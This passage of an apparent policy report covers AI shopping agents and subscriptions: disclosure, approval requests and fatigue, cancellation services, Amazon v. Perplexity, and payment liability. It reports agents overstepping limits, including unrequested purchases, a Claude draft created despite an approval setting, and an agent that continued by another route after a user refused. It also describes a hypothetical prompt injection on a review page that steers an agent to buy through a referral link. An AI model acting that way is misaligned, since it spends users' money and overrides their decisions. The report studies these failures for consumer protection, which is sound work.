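Evidence from financial advice suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest can fail or even backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. In *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures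 on Consumers and Competition* (2004), the FTC economists Lacko and Pappalardo tested disclosures on more than 500 recent mortgage customers. Telling customers what a broker earned led some to avoid the broker's loan and choose a more expensive one.

The e-book experiment suggests the same. With a warning and labels, 56% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The models sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. More specific wording might help, such as "We earn 60 cents for every month you stay" instead of "Sponsored". But providers that are this open may lose users' trust. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a paper on how AI platforms combine ads and subscriptions, cites an experiment in which disclosing an ad made people trust the AI less.

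Disclosure should therefore be a minimum. Ordinary software should add it to the approval screen, since models so often leave it out.

### Should the law ban commissions on subscriptions?

Banning commissions would remove the motive instead of warning about it. Since the end of 2012, the United Kingdom has barred investment advisers from taking commissions from product providers on new retail business. A narrower ban would cover only recurring products. Meta could then earn a fee on a $200 coat but not on a meal kit, so the company would have no commission to lose when a user cancelled.

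Opponents can reply that commissions pay for free agents, and that people who cannot afford $20 a month would lose access to them. Critics of the British ban similarly argue that it left people with small savings unable to find affordable advice. This objection is weaker against a ban limited to subscriptions, because providers could still earn commissions on other sales. But a limited ban would create a new bias toward one-time purchases. If the provider earned 4% on a $120 software licence and nothing on a plan that cost $5 a month, its agent might recommend the licence to someone who needed the software for only two months.

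Sellers could also call the payment an advertising fee, so the ban would have to cover any payment that depends on sign-ups or renewals. The ban would not affect subscriptions that the provider sells itself. A ban on renewal commissions alone would be easier to defend, because a provider could still earn a commission for finding a good service but would get nothing extra when a customer forgets to cancel. Political attention has so far focused on advertising. According to *Monetizing Intelligence*, Senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about their advertising safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot ads aimed at minors.

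### Who should ask the user for approval?

Another remedy would be for a company other than the agent provider to show the user each purchase and ask for approval. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase, but OpenAI supplies both the agent and the wallet. AP2 also lets an agent provider show the approval screen in its own app. An independent bank or wallet could show the recurring price even if the agent had left it out, and would keep a record that the agent provider could not alter.

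But an independent screen can check only the purchase it receives, so it would not detect that the agent skipped a cheaper app because its seller paid nothing. The agent may also have already convinced the user that the more expensive app is better. Banks and card networks are not entirely neutral either, because they usually earn fees when payments go through.

Salvi and colleagues suggest an earlier separation between the part of the system that recommends products and the company's sales goals, so that the recommending model would have no information about which sellers pay. This would address sponsored choices more directly, but the company would still control the model's training and the list of products it is given. A separate approval screen is better suited to catching hidden prices and charges the user never requested.

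## When should an agent stop and ask?

An agent has to save its approval requests for decisions that are worth the user's attention, such as starting a subscription. If it never asks, it can commit the user to charges they never considered. But when an agent asks about everything, the user will approve most requests without reading them, including the one that mattered, and an approval screen that shows the recurring price protects users only if they read it.

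### Do people read approval requests?

Most of the data comes from coding agents, which may ask for permission hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate is weak evidence of approval fatigue by itself, because most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval.

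In a more informative experiment from the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make that check the default. The testers also had no files of their own to lose. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

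Many people turn off an agent's permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent did ask, but the request showed a command whose effect was hard to understand.

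Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but they are also less frequent and describe something the user has an opinion about. A request to start a subscription could share both of these qualities.

The best evidence on purchases is a small experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, including buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. In the second group, a model let routine actions through and sent the rest to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group set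 rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending and three other categories.

| Who decided | Approved the insurance when asked | Approved the lounge pass when asked | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 35% | 32% | 60% |
| A model, then the user | 50% | 39% | 54% |
| The user, through advance rules | 61% | 61% | 40% |

The advance rules protected people least, mainly because they left so much undecided. For spending, 31 of 35 people chose "ask", which only postponed the decision. When the requests came, people often approved things they had earlier said the assistant should never do. The experiment cannot show why this group approved more than the others.

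The group that received the most requests did best, which seems to contradict the idea of approval fatigue. However, 18 requests in one sitting may be too few to tire anyone, and nobody was spending real money. Yan also cites earlier research showing that repeated privacy notices add up to a substantial burden and that people overlook or misunderstand the permissions apps request. People who use shopping agents may be especially prone to this. Kantra (2026), in *Meta wants you to trust Muse, its new AI agent*, points out that people who use an agent to avoid busywork will naturally click through its requests.

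### What do current agents ask before they buy?

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a separate program, Sentinel, that reviews everything the Muse agent tries to do on the internet and can allow it, block it or ask the user for approval. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Lower-risk tasks that users have already authorized go ahead without another request. Meta executives told Axios that they wanted to avoid users approving requests reflexively.

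Stripe, which runs the Link wallet, says that when Muse pays through Link, the user approves each purchase's total in the chat. Approval requires a passkey or a face or fingerprint scan, not a password, according to Link's help page. But Stripe also tells developers that Link users can "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest", so it does not regard approval of each purchase as the only safe arrangement.

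OpenAI requires approval for every purchase a Dot makes. Its earlier agents relied more on the software's judgment about when to ask. OpenAI's *Operator system card* describes confirmation requests before "critical actions" and refusals of high-risk tasks. *ChatGPT agent* describes a later product, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, that would pause for confirmation "when needed".

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried that product and four other agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. They could not set any permissions for the ChatGPT agent's remote browser. Ordinary ChatGPT asked about every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting but still created an email draft without asking. Michael and Roesner conclude that these products often force people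 to choose between constant requests and automated review that they can barely see or control. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps.

Meta, Stripe and Link describe approval rules for individual purchases and set no separate rule for subscriptions. In Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a guide for developers, an approval request contains an amount and an explanation of at least 100 characters. It can also list the seller, the items, and charges such as tax, shipping and tips. It has no fields for the next charge date, how often charges repeat or when they end. The guide's example of a subscription shows a total of $35 and states only that the agent is buying a subscription. An agent could put the renewal terms in the explanation, but the guide contains no instruction to do so.

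Link tells users that they approve only the proposed amount and are responsible for everything their agent buys. For the language app's free trial, the proposed amount would be $0.

### Why recurring charges deserve a stricter rule

A small recurring charge can cost more than a single purchase at the same price, because the mistake repeats until someone notices. The expected loss is roughly:

**chance of error × charge × number of charges before notice**

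The figures below are hypothetical. They assume the agent makes a mistake in 5% of purchases and the user notices an unwanted monthly plan after eight charges.

| Purchase | Chance of error | Charge | Charges before notice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single purchase | 5% | $15 | 1 | $0.75 |
| Monthly plan | 5% | $15 | 8 | $6.00 |

An agent that asks only about purchases above $20 would let both through, although the monthly plan puts eight times as much money at risk. Eight charges before cancelling is plausible. In the newspaper experiment, unwilling subscribers had about a 15% chance of cancelling each month, which means an average of 6.7 charges and an expected loss of $5. Those readers knew they had subscribed, so someone whose agent never mentioned the subscription could take longer to cancel.

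Asking prevents only the errors that the user catches. If the user catches 65% of them, the share of people in Yan's first group who turned down the insurance, a request saves about $0.49 on the single purchase and $3.90 on the monthly plan. If the user catches only 5%, like the tired testers in Anthropic's study, it saves $0.04 and $0.30. The request takes little time, since Yan's first group spent about eight seconds on each decision. A larger drawback, which the formula doesn't include, is that each request may make the user less attentive to the next one.

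The chance of error is the least reliable number in the formula. Some 2025 models paid for every item that a test shop had added to the cart, so 5% would be far too low for an agent on a manipulative site, though it may be too high for a familiar seller with clear terms. The formula also counts the whole charge as a loss, but the user may get a refund or some use out of the service. If the price changes after a trial, each charge has to be added separately. The formula also leaves out the opposite mistake of ending something the user wanted, which could be worse than paying for years if the user loses a cloud account full of family photos.

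How many charges go through before the user notices depends partly on the agent. If the agent reports each new recurring charge the day after the charge appears, and the user reads the report and cancels, the monthly plan costs no more than the single purchase. Prompt reporting can therefore partly substitute for asking first, without delaying the task as asking would.

### Four ways to get a decision

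Agents can use four kinds of rule for recurring commitments. The most important difference is what happens when the user does nothing.

| Rule | If the user does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval each time | The agent does not go ahead | Frequent requests go unread |
| Limits set in advance | The agent acts within the limits | The limits may be vague or out of date |
| Notice with a period to object | The agent goes ahead | The user may not see the notice |
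| Automatic expiry | The commitment ends | The user may lose a service they want |

Limits set in advance reduce the number of requests only if they are specific. "Ask me about spending" leaves every decision for later, whereas "no new subscriptions above $10 a month" settles many of them. Yan suggests that an agent could notice a pattern in the user's answers and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. The confirmation matters because past approvals alone may be a poor reason to stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

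For actions that can be undone, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can stop the agent. This works well for cancelling a streaming service, since the user can usually rejoin. It works less well for signing up, because a user who misses the countdown may also miss the charges that follow.

### From sign-up to disuse

The agent should ask for approval before starting any new subscription, and should not sign up if it gets no answer. Most people start subscriptions far less often than they make purchases, so these requests should be rare enough to stand out. If a standing instruction already names the recurring terms, the agent doesn't need to ask and only needs to report the exact deal before the first charge.

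When a free trial ends, the agent should let it expire unless the user chooses to keep the service. By then the user knows whether they like it, which they could not have known at sign-up. If the seller lets customers keep their remaining free days after cancelling, the agent can turn off renewal on the first day. Otherwise it should ask a few days before the deadline, so that it has time to try again if the first cancellation fails. Some users will miss the message and lose an introductory price. That is usually less harmful than months of unwanted charges, but the agent should not let a home alarm lapse until someone has seen a warning.

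An agent should let unchanged subscriptions renew without asking. If it asked about every renewal, someone with ten monthly subscriptions would get 120 requests a year, and the right answer to nearly all of them would be yes. People who get requests like these learn to approve without reading. The agent should instead report the renewals together, perhaps twice a year, with the yearly cost of each. It should send a separate notice about two weeks before an annual renewal, so that the user has time to object, because a single missed message can cost them a full year's price.

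The six-month expiry that Einav and colleagues simulated would be stricter, but it would cut off people who wanted the service and missed the request. An agent can be more selective than a law and apply expiry only to subscriptions the user seems to have stopped using.

**Price rise.** If the user has set a limit on price increases, the agent should follow it. With a 10% limit, for example, the agent should accept a 4% rise and mention it in the next report, but if the rise is 20%, it should cancel before the renewal date and tell the user. Without a limit, the agent should ask, because the user agreed to the old price. Each request should show the price at sign-up so that the user sees the total increase. Where the law requires advance notice of a new price, as in California, the agent will usually have at least a week to get an answer.

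**Changed terms.** An agent that checks only spending limits will miss it when a plan stays at $15 but adds advertising, a 12-month minimum term or a rule that customers can cancel only by phone. The agent should ask if a change affects what the user gets, how long they must stay or how they can leave. It should not ask about trivial edits, such as corrected punctuation. The agent will sometimes misjudge which changes matter, so it should keep the old terms for the user to compare with the new ones later.

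An agent should ask before renewing a subscription that has gone unused for a long time. If a user has not opened a language app for two months, the agent should ask once whether to keep it and include the amount spent: "You have paid $30 since your last lesson." If the user doesn't answer that message or a reminder, the agent should let the subscription end at the next renewal, provided that the user can rejoin without losing anything important. It should not apply this rule to insurance, backups or alarms. It should also be sure that the service is unused, because an agent that can see only a phone may not know that the user watches a streaming service on the television every night.

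### What should the request show?

A useful request states the total cost over a year, the date of the first charge, the renewal rule and how to end the subscription. If the learner signed up for the language app on 1 March, the request could read:

> The Spanish lessons are free until 7 March. You then pay $15 a month, starting on 8 March, until you cancel, which comes to $180 in the first year. You can cancel in the app's settings or ask me to do it. If you don't answer, I won't sign you up.

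A yearly total can mislead if the user wants the app for only two months, so the monthly price should appear beside it.

Ordinary software should fill in these facts from the seller's order. In Stripe's system, the agent writes the explanation that the user reads, so an agent that has overlooked the renewal will probably leave it out of the explanation. The details should also appear on a screen the agent cannot alter, such as AP2's trusted surface.

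The user needs enough time to answer. Stripe's guide lists a 30-minute limit for responding to a payment request, while Link's help page lists both 30 minutes and 10 minutes. If the request expires, the agent buys nothing, which is the right default for a new subscription. A request about a price rise or the end of a trial should stay open for days.

The agent should also respect the reason for a refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* denied several requests, but the agent continued by another route. A learner who turns down a $15 app subscription is probably not agreeing to a trial of a $12 one. The agent should ask whether the learner objects to that app or to any recurring charge, and remember the answer.

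### People who cannot manage these decisions alone

Some people use an agent because they struggle with the decisions it would send back to them. The right help depends on the difficulty. A blind user may judge an offer well if the agent reads out the same facts that others see on a screen. Someone with severe depression may understand every charge and still be unable to deal with it for months. More requests won't help that person, so the agent should let trials expire and cancel unused subscriptions under rules they have agreed beforehand.

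Asking for approval gives the least protection to people who have trouble weighing an offer, for example because of dementia. They may approve whatever the agent shows them, and each approval creates a record that seems to show consent. A firm rule against new subscriptions would protect them better. Alternatively, the agent could also send requests for new recurring charges to a relative or carer, and go ahead only if both the user and that person approve.

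A relative acting as second approver can exploit the user, and someone who needs help with subscriptions may not want a daughter to see every purchase. The user should choose the approver where possible, share only recurring charges with them, and be able to change the arrangement. The agent should also keep a list of services that must not lapse, such as a phone line or an emergency alarm, because letting one expire automatically could do more harm than an unwanted charge.

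These protections restrict adults who are entitled to spend money unwisely. A reasonable compromise would let users set the restrictions themselves while they are well and lift them after a delay of a day or two. The delay would give someone time to reconsider a subscription they accepted while confused or manic, without permanently taking the decision away from them.

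## Can agents cancel and renegotiate subscriptions for their users?

AI agents can already cancel some subscriptions and ask sellers for lower prices. There is little public evidence of how often agents succeed, and sellers have several ways to keep them out.

### How an agent cancels a subscription

The agent first has to find the subscription. It searches bank and card records for charges from the same seller at regular intervals. This misses free trials, which have not produced a charge yet, and it can miss annual plans if the records cover only a few months. Subscriptions bought through an app store may all appear under the store's name. If the user lets the agent read their email, sign-up confirmations and receipts can fill many of these gaps.

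The agent then has to judge whether the user still wants the service, which a bank record does not show. For example, a second charge for the same streaming service can look like a mistake when a mother is paying for her son's account as well as her own. The agent should ask the user unless a standing instruction covers the case.

There are four main ways to stop the charges:

- **Website.** The agent logs in, finds the cancellation page, declines any offers and presses the final button. It should save the confirmation.
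- **Written message.** The agent sends an email or fills in a contact form. It doesn't need a login, but the seller must be able to match the message to an account.
- **Phone call.** An agent with a synthetic voice waits on hold, answers the security questions and asks for a reference number. The user has to trust it with those answers.
- **Payment block.** The agent asks the user's bank or wallet to refuse the seller's charges.

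After any of these, the agent should check the next statement. A confirmation email is little use if the seller charges the card again.

A payment block stops the charges but doesn't end the contract, because the instruction goes to the bank and the seller hasn't agreed to cancel. Suppose a gym member blocks a $40 monthly charge with five months left on a fixed term. The member may still owe $200, and the gym can add late fees if the contract allows them or send the debt to a collector. A month-to-month streaming service will probably just cut off access when the payment fails. Replacing the card is less reliable than a block, since card networks run services that pass new card numbers to sellers. A block is most useful as a backup when a seller keeps charging after receiving a valid cancellation.

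### What Rowan and other services do

The US finance app Rocket Money launched Rowan, an AI agent that works by text message, on 25 August 2026. Human staff already did similar work for the app's paying members. Moneywise reports that Rocket Money's website gives a total of more than 2.5 million cancelled subscriptions.

Rowan watches a member's linked accounts without being asked and texts them when it notices a price rise or a forgotten subscription. In an example from *What Is Rowan?* (Devereux, 2026), an article by a Rocket Money employee, a member starts a free month of streaming and never uses it. Three weeks later, Rowan asks whether they want to cancel before the first charge. If the member replies "cancel", Rowan contacts the service, ends the trial and confirms.

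Rocket Money's help page, *What is Rowan?*, is more cautious. It says the agent "may be able to start eligible cancellation or negotiation requests" and may ask the member to confirm details first. Neither page gives a success rate. Rocket Companies (2026), the app's parent, says that when Rowan meets an unusual cancellation process, it works out a solution and applies it for every customer. If that works as described, sellers would gain much less from redesigning their cancellation pages than they do when each customer has to work out the process alone. The company also says its staff provide human verification, so Rowan's results will not show what an agent could do unaided.

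Rowan leaves the seller's default in place, so if the member in the example doesn't answer the text, the trial presumably becomes a paid plan. Still, replying with one word is easier than cancelling, so Rowan should work better than an ordinary reminder. Rocket Money could measure and publish the difference.

Rowan comes with the Premium+ plan, which costs $15 a month and includes bill negotiation at no extra fee. Because members pay for it, Rocket Money does not need commissions from sellers to fund it. But the plan is itself a recurring payment, at $180 a year. At the newspaper experiment's average of 6.7 unwanted payments, preventing one $15 subscription would save about $100, so Rowan would have to prevent nearly two a year to cover the plan's price. Texting STOP turns off Rowan's messages. A member whose phone cannot use Rowan has to contact support to return to the cheaper Premium plan.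 Someone who texts STOP and forgets about the plan could keep paying for a subscription they no longer use.

Pine AI, a competing service, advertises an agent that cancels and negotiates through phone calls, emails and web forms. It ranks itself first in its own comparison of such services, which is weak evidence of quality.

General consumer agents can do parts of the same job. Dots can watch a bill for increases, and Muse can send a cancellation email once the user approves. The user's request can be as simple as PYMNTS suggests when it writes that agents are turning forgotten subscriptions into "one-word cancellations", but what happens after the request depends on the seller.

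### Discounts and counteroffers

Renegotiating works best for a service the user wants to keep. The agent notes the old price, looks for a rival's offer and tells the seller that the user will leave unless the bill comes down. Devereux gives the example of an internet bill that has risen by $15 a month. If Rowan reversed that increase for a year, the user would save $180, which is what a year of Premium+ costs.

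Sellers often attach conditions to a discount, such as a commitment to stay for at least 12 more months. An agent that accepts this condition to save $5 a month may leave the user unable to switch to a cheaper provider during that time. Agents should not treat permission to ask for a lower price as permission to accept a longer contract.

An agent told to cancel a subscription should decline every offer the seller makes, unless the user has said what would change their mind. Suppose the agent is cancelling a $15-a-month plan and the seller offers half price for three months. An agent that looks only for savings might accept. The user would then pay $22.50 over three months for a service they don't use, and $15 a month after that.

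Sellers could also write offers for software to read, using the techniques that swayed agents in the marketplace experiments, though this is more a prospect than a documented practice. An agent provider can easily defend against it by having ordinary code check that the subscription's final status is "cancelled".

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Many cancellations require the agent to use the seller's website, and sellers disagree with agent providers about whether it may. The leading American case concerns shopping and involves Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can use Amazon's shop for its user. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that, about a year before the dispute became public, Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using agents in its shop. Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released Comet.

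Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter before suing Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect.

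On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw the order out. Its reasoning depends on how Comet works:

1. The browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon, as any browser does.
2. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for using the page, and the assistant carries them out.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user is the one entering Amazon's site and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent.

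The judges limited their decision to hacking law and the facts before them. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns that an agent provider could still face claims under contract or tort law, and advises providers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents use. Many agents run on the provider's computers so they can keep working while the user's laptop is shut. If such an agent logs in to cancel a subscription, the provider cannot rely on the fact that decided the Comet case.

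Amazon again asked the Ninth Circuit to intervene and lost on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was inconsistent with its own servers. The accusation could matter greatly because the ruling depends on a description of how Comet communicates.

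The ruling removed one of Amazon's legal options against agents but did not require Amazon to let them in. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Muse users who tried to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted. A block on the whole site would also stop Muse from cancelling a Prime membership, so the member would have to cancel it personally.

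Users take some risk too. In a footnote, the court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, whose comments appear with McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue users. Suing customers would be terrible publicity, and closing their accounts seems a more realistic threat.

### Are the sellers' security concerns justified?

Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta says that passwords and payment details are kept in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Both companies could be right, because Meta could store a password while hiding it from the language model. A thief who broke into that storage might gain access to accounts at hundreds of sellers.

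Sellers also have reason to worry about who sent the agent. Someone with a stolen password could use an agent to cancel a victim's phone line, and an abusive former partner could cancel a home alarm subscription. Fraud checks often look for automated behaviour, so an agent that hides that it is automated makes an honest customer look like an attacker. It is therefore reasonable to require agents to identify themselves.

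However, identification also makes blocking easier. In November 2025, Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had added rules against ChatGPT-User, the program ChatGPT uses to fetch live information from websites. The rules are requests to stay away, listed in a file for automated visitors, and EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that a program can ignore them because they are not legally binding. A provider that identifies its agent and obeys such requests loses access, while one that does neither may get in, so sellers who want agents to identify themselves and follow the rules need to offer something in return.

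Security may not be Amazon's only motive. Perplexity argues that Amazon fears losing the ads people see while they shop, and SiliconANGLE puts the revenue at stake in the tens of billions of dollars. Amazon disputes that motive and says it was worried about a worse shopping experience, according to FindLaw.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison has some force for new purchases, since a shop can usually choose how it sells, but little for cancellations. A person who cancels is already the seller's customer and has a right to leave, and the seller should not be able to make leaving harder by refusing to deal with the customer's software.

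### Must a seller accept a cancellation from an agent?

No American court appears to have decided whether an agent can validly cancel a subscription for its user, and ROSCA does not settle the question. But if an agent logs in and presses the cancel button, the seller will have trouble arguing that the cancellation is invalid. The seller receives the same signal it would from a human customer, and it would treat an agent's click on the sign-up button as binding. The Ninth Circuit's view that the assistant is the user's tool supports this conclusion, although the court was interpreting a different law.

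A company that sells a subscription online would struggle to justify requiring the account holder to appear in person to cancel it. California's law rules this out, and elsewhere in the United States an office visit would hardly count as one of the "simple mechanisms" that ROSCA requires.

When a cancellation arrives by email or phone, the seller needs to check that it is genuine. How much proof it requires should depend on the harm a false cancellation could cause. For a music service, a name and enough detail to identify the contract ought to be enough, and the EU's online withdrawal function requires no more than that. The seller can also send a notice to the customer's registered address with a simple way to undo the cancellation. For a phone line or an alarm, the seller can fairly require the account holder to confirm with a passkey or a face scan. A code sent by email would be weaker,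 since an agent that reads the inbox can enter it without the account holder.

Asking for proof can also become a new way to obstruct cancellation. If a seller takes nine days to check an agent's authority and the subscription renews on the eighth day, the seller charges for another month because of its own delay. The cancellation should therefore count from the day the first request arrived, provided the user confirms it.

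### When cancelling does harm

A mistaken cancellation can do more harm than the charge it prevents. If an agent cancels a user's old $8-a-month plan that now costs new customers $14, rejoining costs the user an extra $72 a year. Cancelling a family plan cuts off everyone on it, and a cloud storage company may delete the user's files after a grace period. Ending a fixed-term contract early can also trigger a fee larger than the remaining payments.

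Before cancelling a subscription, an agent should check for these consequences and tell the user about any it finds. It can export the user's data first and, where the seller allows it, turn off renewal instead of closing the account. The user then has the rest of the paid period to notice a mistake. A provider that advertises how many subscriptions its agent has cancelled should also report how many its users restarted soon afterwards, because judging an agent only by its number of cancellations encourages it to cancel too readily.

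### Will agents end subscription traps?

Subscription traps depend on customers who forget to cancel or give up trying, and software does neither. Agents will probably reduce the problem for the people who use them, most of all when the seller is honest and the customer has simply forgotten. For now, though, an agent may fail because the user doesn't connect the right account or answer a text message, or because the seller refuses to deal with the agent.

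The effect on people without agents depends on how services change their prices. In the card study, about 47% of the average service's revenue came from inertia. If a fifth of its subscribers had agents that made them fully attentive, it would lose roughly 9% of its revenue. To recover that from the remaining subscribers, it would have to raise prices by about 10%, assuming nobody left because of the increase. People without agents would then pay the higher price, including for subscriptions they had forgotten.

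The people who don't have an agent may be the ones who most need help. Rowan, for example, requires a $15 plan, an American mobile number, and a phone and carrier that support a newer kind of text message. Less educated people, on whom mild dark patterns work especially well, may be less likely to pay for an agent. Rules on reminders and easy cancelling protect customers whether or not they have an agent.

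Prices might not rise by that much, because sellers would gain some of the cautious customers who now avoid trials that renew automatically. They would still lose the payments of people who forget to cancel, and which effect is larger will vary by service. Sellers that depend mainly on customers not getting around to cancelling could lose the most. Free trials may become rarer or shorter, since forgotten renewals help to pay for them. Discounts for people who threaten to leave may also shrink. Sellers can afford these discounts while few customers ask, but they would have good reason to stop offering them if every agent asked each year.

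Some sellers may stop offering subscriptions for certain products. PYMNTS reports that service and content providers are moving toward charging for each use, often a few cents, and that payment systems from Stripe, Visa and others now let agents pay this way. Someone who reads four articles a month might pay less than they would for a newspaper subscription, and a forgotten service would cost nothing. A heavy reader could pay more, and the bill would depend on how much the agent chose to use. An agent that opens 300 articles to answer one question could spend $15 at five cents each.

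## Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions?

Suppose a user asks an agent to subscribe to a photo-editing service and spend no more than $20 a month. The agent accepts a plan at "$20 a month, billed annually", and the seller charges $240 on the first day. The average cost is within the limit, but the user wanted to be able to cancel after any month. If they stop using the service after two months, they have lost $200.

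There are three ways this could have happened:

- **Misread instruction.** The seller stated the annual billing clearly, but the agent took $20 a month to mean an average.
- **Hidden term.** The seller put the annual billing behind a link, and the agent missed it.
- **Intruder.** Someone planted a prompt injection on a review page that made the agent buy the annual plan through a referral link. The intruder earns a commission, and the seller knows nothing about it.

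The user's bank receives the same request whether or not the agent followed its instructions, for example $240 from a valid card to a genuine seller. Whether the user gets the money back depends on those instructions, which the bank cannot see, and on the type of payment and the country.

### Debit cards and bank accounts in the United States

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, covers debit card payments too. It has special protections for preauthorized transfers, which the consumer authorizes in advance to recur at "substantially regular intervals". The consumer must have signed or "similarly authenticated" a written authorization, and the company that obtains it must give the consumer a copy. If the amount will differ from the previous charge or from the agreed amount, the seller or the bank must send written notice at least ten days before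 the charge. The consumer can agree to go without this notice when the amount falls within a certain range.

Consumers can also stop a preauthorized transfer by telling their bank at least three business days before the scheduled date. A phone call is enough at first, but the bank may require written confirmation within 14 days.

For the annual plan, these rights mainly protect against next year's charge. A user who discovers the plan in March can have the bank stop the January renewal. To recover the first $240 from the bank, the user would usually have to show that the payment was unauthorized.

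The eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer started "without actual authority" and that gave the consumer no benefit. The consumer's loss from such a transfer is limited, usually to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days. But the definition excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave the "access device" to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account, which is broad enough to include a saved login.

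Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* (2016), a consumer who lends a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission given.

An agent fits this rule awkwardly, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. A court could decide that the user started the payment, with the agent as a tool, or that the agent provider started it, using access the user had supplied. Either way, the user would probably bear the loss from a misread instruction. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), whose members include the largest American banks, likewise warns that the usual limit on consumers' losses may not apply when agents are involved. However, no regulator or court has yet ruled on the question, according to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article on American banks' terms.

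The user could instead argue that the payment was an error, because Regulation E requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorized ones. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly cover losses from agents' mistakes. But the bank sent the requested amount to the right seller. The transfer conflicted only with the user's instructions to the agent, which the bank never received.

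The user has a stronger claim when an intruder manipulates the agent into making a payment. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorized if a thief obtained the access device by fraud or robbery. Here, though, the intruder never obtained the card and only influenced the software that could use it. The bank would argue that the payment came from an agent the user had chosen to trust, and the user would reply that they never gave the intruder any access. The user's reading seems better, because the law is meant to protect people from strangers who take their money.

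Regulation E helps the user least when the seller hid the annual billing, because its refund rules cover unauthorized payments and errors, not dishonesty by the seller. The user would have to pursue the seller under consumer law or rely on the card network's rules.

### Credit cards

Federal law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorized credit card use to $50, and the bank must prove that the use was authorized. But the credit card rules define authority more broadly than the debit card rules do, adding implied and apparent authority under state law. Saving a card with an agent may be enough to create apparent authority, so a misread instruction will probably cost the user $240 here too.

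If the seller hid the annual billing, a credit card is much more useful. The user can dispute a billing error in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows it, and doesn't have to pay the disputed amount during the investigation. Billing errors include charges for services that the seller did not deliver as agreed, which may cover a monthly plan that turned out to be annual.

Cardholders can also raise some complaints about a seller against the bank that issued the card. They must first try to resolve the dispute with the seller. The purchase must have cost more than $50 and taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address, a condition that is hard to apply to online purchases. The right covers only the part of the price that is still unpaid, so a user whose card bill is set to be paid automatically in full may lose it before anyone notices the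 annual plan.

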